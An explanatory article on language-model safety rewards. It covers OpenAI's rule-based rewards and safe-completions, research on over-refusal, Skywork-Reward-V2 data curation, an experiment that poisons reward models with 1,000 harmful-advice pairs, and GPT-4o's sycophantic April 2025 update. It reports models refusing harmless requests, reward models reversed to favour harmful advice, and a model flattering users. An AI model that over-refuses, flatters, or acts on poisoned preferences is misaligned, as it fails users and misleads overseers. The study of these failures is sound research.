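Flawed instructions can spoil preference labels even when labellers follow them carefully. OpenAI had this problem with its own safety comparisons, so it developed a reward based on written rules, which a language model checks during training. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and compares it with human labels. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* dates its use to the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, in 2025, the company began rewarding the model for how safe and useful its answer is, instead of for whether it was right to refuse.

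### What unclear instructions do to labels

When instructions leave gaps, labellers fill them with their own views. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some labellers ranking responses about self-harm preferred those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* that people can't really follow an instruction to pick the safer response, because safety is subjective. She argued that an instruction precise enough to follow amounts to the same rules that OpenAI gives a model.

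Policies also change. Weng said that OpenAI spent a long time discussing the details of a policy, and that the policy might already have changed by the time the discussion ended. A reward model trained on the old labels then rewards behaviour that the company no longer wants, and replacing those labels is slow and expensive.

Mu and colleagues sent several thousand safety-related prompts, with detailed instructions, to labellers who had worked with similar instructions for months. The labellers collected four responses to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The researchers asked for varied responses but didn't specify how many of the harmless prompts should have a refusal among their four responses. Only a third did, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones.

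These safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but the policy trained against it refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set, while scoring perfectly on safety. The labels could all have been right, but the data included too few cases in which refusing was wrong, and the reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful answers. The researchers fixed the data by replacing one imperfect response to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50.

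### Turning a policy into yes-or-no questions

The rule-based method starts with a policy that sorts requests into categories and assigns each category one of three response types. In a hard refusal, the model should briefly apologise and say that it can't help. In a soft refusal, which the policy requires when a user wants to self-harm, it should acknowledge the user's emotional state and decline to give methods. It should comply with all other requests, including those that only resemble harmful ones, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

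The researchers then write propositions, which are simple true-or-false statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's morals. They had found that language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate a whole response against a long policy.

A language model called the grader reads the prompt and response and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" is called a feature. The method also multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely the response is to belong to each of five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed", and rescales the results to sum to one. These class probabilities are features too. A hard refusal has 20 features in total.

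The total reward adds a weighted sum of the features φ to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

Constitutional AI also used a language model's judgements, but only to label data for a reward model. Rule-based rewards add the grader's answers directly to the reward, so no reward model has to learn the rules from examples. If the policy refuses a harmless request during training, the rules penalise that response immediately.

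### One request that calls for a refusal

The earlier email question is a request for criminal advice, so the policy requires a hard refusal. The table uses three propositions and invented numbers, with weights of 1 for refusing, −1.5 for judgemental language and −3.5 for disallowed content.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgemental | Disallowed | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
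| Short apology and refusal | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.92 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Break-in instructions | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.97 | −0.42 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the break-in instructions first, but the rules rank them last and also distinguish the polite refusal from the scolding one.

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request like this one, they might ask for an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with disallowed content. The policy's rules determine how the four rank, so nobody has to compare them by hand. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the questions they asked the grader.

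The weights minimise the average of a hinge loss over all pairs in which the rules rank response a above response b:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; 1 - [R_{\text{total}}(a) - R_{\text{total}}(b)]\big).$$

With all the weights at zero, the three pairs in the example have losses of 1.2, 3.0 and 2.8. With the weights above, the better response in each pair scores more than 1 point higher than the worse one, so all three losses are zero. A laptop can fit the weights in minutes because there are only about 20 for each response type.

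The rules are strict about style, and a hard refusal should not mention the law or add anything beyond the refusal. In the first version of this example, the chatbot declined, said that breaking in would be a crime, and offered to help separate the couple's shared accounts. That response is less than ideal under these rules.

### Keeping the rules in proportion

If the weights are too small, the helpfulness score alone determines the reward, and if they are too large, the policy is optimised only for the rules and not for the quality of its answers. The hinge loss helps with both problems. It penalises weights that leave a better response less than 1 point ahead, but does not fall further once the lead exceeds 1 point. A Bradley–Terry loss would keep falling as the lead grew. The researchers also added weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, and chose the strongest setting that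 did not increase ranking mistakes on held-out data.

OpenAI's researchers could check the combined reward before training a policy by counting how often it ranked a flawed response above the ideal one. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for harmless requests. With the smallest grader, the rates were 5%, 23% and 33%. About 300 prompts per response type were enough to keep the error rate low.

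This check has a weakness because Mu and colleagues had already used the grader to help select the test data, applying their rules to confirm that each synthetic response had the intended traits. If the grader consistently misclassified some kind of response, the problem might not show up in the error rate.

They also trained policies with hand-set weights at two strengths. These results are for a medium-sized model. The figures follow the paper's text and charts, because its table of raw results seems to have the safety and over-refusal headings swapped.

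| Source of the safety reward | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless prompts answered | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rules, small weights set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Rules, ten times those weights | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human labels | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |

The small weights discouraged disallowed content but had almost no effect on how the model phrased its refusals. Making them ten times larger improved style and safety, but the model refused more harmless requests. The fitted weights gave the lowest over-refusal of the four, but safety was somewhat lower.

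### The comparison with human labels

In the main experiment, Mu and colleagues trained three policies of roughly GPT-4's size. The first used only helpfulness data, the second added the repaired human safety labels, and the third added the rules instead. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which policy produced them.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless prompts answered | F1 |
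|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the two percentages, a and b, as 2ab/(a + b), which gives a result closer to the lower one. Training on human labels scored lower on this measure than no safety training, which is a reason to examine the measure more closely.

The first percentage counts all responses, and 283 of the 353 prompts were harmless. If all the disallowed content came in answer to the 70 harmful prompts, the policy trained only on helpfulness gave harmful answers to roughly a third of them, and the policy trained with rules did so for about one in seven. A separate test used 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The rule-based grader classified 31% of responses as unsafe after training on helpfulness alone,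 4% after training with rules and 0.2% after training with human labels.

The rules therefore greatly reduced over-refusal, but the human labels still produced the safer model. F1 gives equal weight to refusing a harmless question and answering a harmful one, so a developer who considers the second much worse might choose the human labels. How much the rules help also depends on the prompts. On XSTest's harmless questions, the policy trained on human labels answered 95.5% and the one trained with rules answered 99.5%, a much smaller gap than in the main test.

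The rules could also correct a reward model that favoured refusals. When the researchers added them to the reward model fitted to human safety labels, the medium-sized policy model answered 16 percentage points more of the harmless prompts. Adding them to a reward model with outdated safety labels increased the share answered by about 10 points and also improved safety. Developers can therefore use rules to adapt a reward model trained on old labels to a new safety policy, without collecting the data again.

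### Where the rules can fail

The largest grader's accuracy averaged about 94% across the propositions, compared with 75% for the next largest. The largest grader was only 83% accurate at judging whether a response fully answered the request. OpenAI also warns that a biased grader can pass its biases on to the policy, with fewer people involved who might notice.

Even an accurate grader can still reward the wrong response if the method applies the wrong rules to a prompt. An automated system assigned each training prompt its response type, and human labellers disagreed with its choice for 15% of the prompts it had marked for compliance and 10% of those it had marked for hard refusal. If the system misclassifies a locked-out user's question as a request for criminal advice, the reward will favour a refusal.

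Policies can also learn behaviour that no rule covers. *RUBAS* (2026), which applies written safety criteria to AI agents, adds a penalty of 0.6 for leaving out the reasoning, because a policy could otherwise satisfy the safety criteria by writing none.

The helpfulness reward model is also a weak point. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so the rules can lower a response's score by at most a fixed amount, while the helpfulness score has no such limit. In the worked example, the rules subtract 3.42 points from the break-in instructions. If the policy learned to write instructions with a helpfulness score of 6, their total would be 2.58, which is higher than the polite refusal's score. The weights also depend on the reward model's scale, so developers should refit them whenever they replace that model.

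### Why OpenAI moved away from refusals

Rules of this kind require a decision about the request before the answer is assessed. This is difficult for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example about fireworks. A user asks what battery, wiring and current will reliably ignite a pyrotechnic mixture from 25 metres away. OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned to either comply or refuse, treated this as a technical exercise and gave full calculations. When the same question began by asking how to light the mixture at a distance, o3 refused. Both versions requested the same information, so a malicious user could get it by rewording the question.

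OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents safe-completion training as a further step after rule-based rewards. The method judges the model's answer rather than the user's request. In one example, GPT-5 declined to give the requested specifications but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

The safe-completion method required OpenAI to rewrite its policy on illicit behaviour. The policy now restricts answers based on whether they would make the harm meaningfully easier to carry out, rather than whether the user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing. For example, a model may now describe car thieves' common methods in general terms but may not give a procedure. It should still refuse if a user states a clear intent to do harm, even when the information itself would be allowed.

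Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to reason about the written policy and choose among a full answer, a partial answer with a safe level of detail, and a refusal with alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning with a new reward.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

One reward model gives the final answer a safety score s, and another gives it a helpfulness score h. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

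$$r = h \cdot s.$$

An answer that fully follows the policy gets a safety score of 1, one that seriously violates it gets 0, and one with a minor violation gets a score in between. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The scores below for the email question are again invented.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
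|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with advice on separating accounts | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Refusal that hints at the method | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

More thorough instructions cannot raise the first reward, because it is multiplied by a safety score of zero. If all of a model's answers are this unsafe, they all get 0, so training does not reinforce the mildest of them. Multiplying the scores also makes a bare refusal a poor choice, because the refusal with advice, which the older rules marked down, now earns six times as much.

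The last row shows a gap between the reward and the aim Yuan and colleagues describe, which is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. Because the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, extra helpfulness can make up for any violation with a safety score above zero. Safe RLHF's limit on average cost also allowed some harm, but it did so by letting a safe answer to one prompt make up for an unsafe answer to another, whereas here the trade happens within a single answer. How much this matters depends on how low the safety reward model scores borderline content.

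### Safe-completions against refusal training

In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained and compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The test prompts were about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, and a language model graded four answers to each.

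In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts about the same. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The controlled result is better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 Thinking is also more capable than o3.

People then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. Three to five reviewers judged each pair.

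| Model | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The language model's grades showed an even larger gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts, of more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of this gain follows from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and good alternatives 3, because the new reward encourages the model being trained to add such advice and alternatives. The human reviewers had no such scale, so their preference is more persuasive.

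Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On a set of 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled experiment, human reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers after safe-completion training.

The controlled model became slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these extra failures were probably minor. A model that tries to help with part of a request has more opportunities to reveal too much than one that only refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the refusal while steering the model to add explanations and alternatives.

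### How harmless words come to trigger refusals

Neither method explains why a model starts refusing harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the harmless parts of harmful training prompts. For example, a model that learns to refuse a request for help making a fake testimonial video can also come to associate refusal with the harmless parts of that request, such as asking for help or mentioning making a video.

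To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these cleaned prompts. After fine-tuning on only harmful prompts and refusals, it refused all of them. It still refused 96% when GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts so loosely that many original details were lost.

Adding harmless training data should prevent this, but the data have to resemble the harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples based on the cleaned prompts. The model refused 96% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark when trained with the ordinary instructions, but 1% when trained with the matched examples. On a harder set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the matched examples reduced refusals from nearly 100% to 59%,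 still far above the 17% before safety training. But they also raised the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 1.4% to 8.0%.

The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a crude test that would count a safe partial answer to a harmful prompt as a successful attack. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, but the result fits what happened to OpenAI's first reward model, whose training data had plenty of good refusals but too few bad ones.

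### Putting over-refusal into the reward

Several groups now score over-refusal separately. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) follows the style of OpenAI's rule-based rewards. A safe response to a sensitive prompt earns 0.5, plus another 1.0 if it isn't a needless refusal, so a needless refusal earns a third of the maximum.

The balance between the two scores can be unstable. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, describes a reward that subtracts a penalty for refusing harmless requests. When the weights on safety and over-refusal were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The final version gives safety a much larger weight.

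*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains two models together, one to answer the user and the other to give feedback on safety. Together they gave fewer unsafe answers and fewer needless refusals than the answering model did alone. This required no general helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning.

Reasoning models raise a further question, because the reward can also apply to the reasoning they write before an answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that this reasoning often just justified a decision the model seemed to have made already. They wanted their model to consider the harmful reading of a prompt before deciding, so they gave it two opposing rewards on harmful prompts:

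$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min(H_{\text{reasoning}},\, 0.3), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - H_{\text{answer}},$$

where H is a harmfulness score from OpenAI's moderation system. The model earns up to 0.3 for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and up to 1 for giving a safe answer. On harmless prompts, the reward is for helpfulness alone.

Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and applied the total to everything the model wrote. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts got worse. Training became stable when they applied each reward only to its own part of the text. They report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among open models of its size and type.

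*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view of harmful reasoning. It points out that such reasoning can reveal dangerous details even when the final answer is a refusal, so its reward requires the reasoning to be free of malicious content. Which approach is safer depends partly on who can read the reasoning. The reward also covers whether the model assesses the risk explicitly, whether its answer agrees with that assessment, and whether the answer is useful. The paper calls these rewards "verifiable", but a language model scores them, so they can contain the same kinds of error as OpenAI's grader.

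Sun and colleagues also try to stop safety training from damaging other abilities. At each step, they calculate the direction that would most improve safety, g_s, and the direction that would most improve general reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of g_s:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\, g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

For example, if the safety update g_s is (1, −1) and the reasoning update g_r is (0, 1), the safety update would undo some of the reasoning update. The formula changes g_s to (1, 0), which doesn't affect reasoning. This protection is exact only for very small steps, and when the two updates conflict severely, the formula removes most of the safety update. Sun and colleagues report better safety and less over-refusal on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

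Model size can matter as much as the design of the reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training on a mix of harmless, borderline and harmful prompts. Reinforcement learning still tended to make the model better at refusing harmful requests and worse at answering harmless ones, and a later stage of training had the reverse effect. In early versions, the developers enlarged the safety "teacher" model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and method. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% relative to its previous rate, while the pass rate on harmful requests dropped by 3.1%.

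## Skywork-Reward-V2, from large-scale curation to reversal by 1,000 pairs

Skywork AI, which publishes open reward models, kept its networks at 8 billion parameters or fewer and worked on the preference data, whereas Beam's developers reduced over-refusal by making one model five times larger. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how people and language models cut a pool of 40 million public preference pairs to 26 million. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B outscored every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks. Fifteen months later, Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, reversed that model's judgement of advice with 1,000 further pairs, while its score on a standard safety test fell by only 7 to 11 points.

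### Choosing 26 million pairs from 40 million

Pooling public datasets does little by itself to improve a reward model. The Skywork team trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets and another on all of them. The combined data gave an average benchmark score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF gave the lowest score, 44.8. Most of these benchmarks test general quality, so the low score is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's workers recognised harm. It is consistent with Anthropic's finding that a reward model trained only on harmlessness data performs badly on helpfulness.

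In the first stage of curation, fewer than 20 annotators together checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 100,000 in total. For each pair, a language model supplied notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer needed. Annotators could use search engines and chatbots to check facts or code, but had to make the final decision themselves.

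The team then repeated a cycle eight times. It trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-verified pairs. For each test pair, it searched the unchecked pool for similar ones. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct response, the number of similar pairs retrieved was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5.\end{cases}$$

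Each pair that the model got wrong brought in eight others. A pair it got right brought in three others if its confidence was 73%, and one if its confidence was 95%. The new data therefore came mostly from areas where the reward model was weak. Several language models labelled these pairs by repeated voting, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. This stage produced about a million pairs.

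The second stage covered the rest of the pool without further human labelling. It used two reward models as filters, the best one from the first stage and a "gold" one trained only on human-verified pairs. This gold model stood in for the annotators, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold model defined the truth. A pair stayed in the dataset if its original label matched the preference of the gold model and that of either the other reward model or a group of language-model judges. When people reviewed samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older Skywork reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

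The standard models use only the 26 million pairs that passed the filter. An experimental version also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed, and scored higher on all seven benchmarks. Reversing labels had damaged training on PKU-SafeRLHF in the earlier comparison of cleaning methods, so the benefit probably depends on the filter and the data.

### Quantity and curation

The team used an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, to separate the effects of quantity and curation. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve performance. The next table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained before and after the eight first-stage cycles.

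| Training data | Starting set | After eight cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Curating the data with human guidance raised scores by 4.8 points over AI filtering alone. More data helped once it was curated, but 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early dataset, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to outscore the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

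The value of human labels depended heavily on the information and tools annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points. Adding the language model's notes increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and other tools increased it to 3.2. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using labels from well-equipped annotators than for using human labels in general.

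This process may suit facts and code better than judgements of harm. The team prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those an annotator could not decide on. A pair containing a refusal that hints at how to guess security questions could easily have been discarded. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

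*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the seven benchmarks, which contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the first five areas, a reward model scores four responses, of which one is correct, and passes if that one scores highest. Guessing would give 25%. Picking the correct response from four is harder than ordering a pair. A reward model that was right in 90% of comparisons, with independent errors, would rank the correct response above all three others only 73% of the time.

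The safety part has 450 prompts based on CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply carry out. Each prompt comes with one response that declines, fully or partly, and three that comply. In one example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response refuses because of the risk of infection and scarring. Most recent language models declined such requests, so the researchers also used deliberately unsafe models and special instructions to get enough compliant responses. GPT-4o judged the responses against written criteria, and the researchers checked every example by hand. They left out several categories where people disagree about what a model should do.

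Because the correct response is always a refusal, a reward model that preferred a refusal for every prompt would score 100%. The safety score therefore cannot measure over-refusal. The first RewardBench, by contrast, included prompts that a model should answer, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024).

The Llama 3.1 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 96.7% for safety. Skywork's previous 27-billion-parameter model had already scored 96.9%, so there was little room for improvement on this test. The new data made a larger difference on the harmlessness part of RMB, a benchmark that uses GPT-4's ratings with human checks. The new 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.8% on that part, compared with 56.8% for its predecessor and 68.2% for GPT-4o.

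### From benchmark scores to trained policies

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts well how it will perform in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The seven benchmarks covered skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall, but not harm.

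The link was much weaker for PPO. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3, against 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tasks. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward models used for PPO | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
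| Same family, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on a different post-trained model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score was a useful warning, but among the nine models in the first row, benchmark scores varied by 19 points while the resulting policies varied by about 1 point. The three highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares its pretraining with Tulu but was trained differently afterwards. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

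The first RewardBench predicted policy quality even less well. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among the top models, higher scores correlated with worse policies. Skywork's gains did carry over to a policy in its own test. A Llama policy trained with the new reward model averaged 40.9 on four general chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when trained with the older 27-billion-parameter one. These benchmarks do not measure harm separately either.

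### Reversing the preference for sound advice

Puri and Prakash tested whether a reward model could develop emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data causes harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. Earlier research had found this in language models. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, each on 1,000 pairs from one domain, either medical or financial advice. Each pair contained a sound response and a plausible but harmful one, with the harmful one labelled as chosen.

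In one medical pair, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. The sound response says a doctor should see her that day, while the harmful one says urgent care is usually unnecessary. Sound and harmful responses were similar in length and caution, so the reward model could not easily tell them apart by style. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 799 test pairs in eight domains. Using different generators reduced the chance that the reward model had merely learned one generator's habits.

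Both original reward models preferred the sound advice in every test pair. The table shows the results after fine-tuning small added modules (LoRA) with the network's weights stored at 4-bit precision. The researchers ran RewardBench 2 at 16-bit precision.

| Reward model and training domain | Harmful advice preferred in the other seven domains | RewardBench 2 safety | RewardBench 2 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
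| Llama, original | 0% | 96.3 | 83.8 |
| Llama, medical | 86.0% | 85.3 | 78.5 |
| Llama, financial | 97.3% | 89.8 | 79.0 |
| Qwen, original | 0% | 94.0 | 77.9 |
| Qwen, medical | 90.3% | 81.8 | 74.4 |
| Qwen, financial | 95.1% | 82.2 | 74.8 |

The percentages for harmful advice are averages of the results for each domain. The paper also gives totals of 94.9% for the Llama model trained on financial advice and 91.4% for the Qwen model trained on medical advice, but these totals do not match its domain results. Fine-tuning all the Llama model's weights on medical advice gave a similar reversal of about 92% in the other domains.

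A developer who saw only the altered model's safety score of 85.3 would have little reason for suspicion, because the best of Malik and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter reward models scored between about 81 and 92 for safety. Comparing the altered model with the original would reveal more, since errors had risen from 3.7% to 14.7%.

The benchmark missed most of the damage partly because its prompts are requests that a model should decline, whereas the altered models had learned to prefer bad answers to legitimate questions. The reversal was also weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so the models had not come to prefer every kind of harm. Across eight such questions, the Llama model preferred the harmful response in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training.

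The same 1,000 pairs had less effect on language models. Puri and Prakash trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and checked which response it gave a higher probability, adjusted for length. The share of cases in which it favoured the harmful advice rose from 25% to 67% with medical data and 71% with financial data. For Qwen3 8B, the share rose from 23% to 30% and 31%. The comparison with reward models is approximate, because a reward model is trained to output a score, while a language model's probabilities also reflect how natural the wording is.

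### Politeness training and the scale of scores

Puri and Prakash tested whether any narrow fine-tuning could disturb the reward models, regardless of the labels. They fine-tuned the Llama model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the chosen one was more polite. The model still scored sound advice higher in 90.5% of the test pairs, but its average margin in favour of that advice fell from 37.06 to 2.98. The average scores below are derived from the measurements in their paper.

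| Llama reward model | Sound advice | Harmful advice | Margin in favour of sound advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.1 | −7.0 | 37.1 |
| Politeness training | 0.1 | −2.9 | 3.0 |
| Harmful medical training | 0.0 | 2.6 | −2.6 |
| Harmful financial training | −0.8 | 2.8 | −3.6 |

Harmless data were therefore enough to disrupt the reward scale. A developer who had accepted responses scoring above 10 would now reject nearly all the sound advice. With the same KL penalty, margins 12 times smaller would also influence the policy much less, unless the developer normalised the rewards. RewardBench 2's accuracy scores do not reflect the shrinkage, because they depend only on which response scores highest.

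The training loss may explain part of the shrinkage in scores, because it included a centring penalty with a weight of 0.01. If the penalty had the same form as Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty, two sound responses scoring 30 each would add 0.01 × (30 + 30)² = 36 to the loss. The ordinary loss for two equal scores is 0.69, so training would quickly pull both scores toward zero. The researchers did not isolate this effect, and narrow fine-tuning without the penalty might compress the scores less.

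The model also learned more than politeness from the control, because the chosen responses tended to be longer, more cautious and less specific. Puri and Prakash suggest this may explain why the model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of pairs, since their harmful responses were also more reassuring.

### Two changes inside the network

A reward model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Its final layer compares this arrow, h, with a fixed scoring direction, w. The score is

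$$r = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert \cos\alpha,$$

where α is the angle between them. The arrows all had nearly the same length, about 145, and w had a length of about 1, so the angle determined almost everything. An angle below 90° gives a positive score, and one above 90° gives a negative score. In the original Llama model, the average arrow was at 78° for sound advice and 93° for harmful advice.

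Fine-tuning first reduced the typical angle between the vectors for the sound and harmful responses to the same prompt from 28° to about 4°. Both vectors were then close to 90° from the scoring direction. Puri and Prakash call this "compression". It happened with both polite and harmful training data.

The second change, a small rotation that occurred only with harmful data, left the harmful responses 1.0° to 1.4° closer to the scoring direction than the sound ones. Near 90°, one degree changes the score by about 2.5 points, so the rotation was enough to reverse the order once the original gap had almost disappeared.

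Compression came before reversal. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the difference between the two average angles in the Llama model had shrunk by about 70%, but the model still preferred sound advice in 92% of pairs with medical training and 97% with financial training. This order does not prove that a reversal requires compression. Puri and Prakash suggest testing that by fine-tuning a model while forcing it to keep its original margins.

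### How far the result reaches

Language models wrote all the advice, and the training and test pairs came from similar instructions. Both base reward models came from Skywork, and the researchers ran almost every configuration only once. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on an altered reward model, so they did not show that the reversal would spread to a chatbot. Some damage is plausible, because in Malik and colleagues' experiment the worst reward model with flipped labels lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. But that reward model scored only 6.1 on RewardBench 2, so testing on that benchmark would have revealed the problem.

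The size of the Skywork dataset did not prevent the reversal, because the final round of training used only the 1,000 pairs. If they had been mixed into the original 26 million, they would have been one pair in 26,000 and would probably have had far less effect. Someone could also insert reversed labels deliberately, so developers have reason to check where preference data and downloaded reward models come from. The original reward models ranked all 799 test pairs opposite to the reversed labels, which suggests that a consistency filter like Skywork's would have flagged such data before the final round.

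## Two reward failures in released OpenAI models

Puri and Prakash never trained a chatbot on their altered reward models, but OpenAI has twice released models whose odd behaviour it traced to a reward. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. From November 2025, newer models started mentioning goblins. The flattery involved a reward for answers that users liked, and the goblins involved a reward for a playful style. Neither problem began in a reward for harmlessness.

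### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April, and users complained almost at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that when one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

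Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

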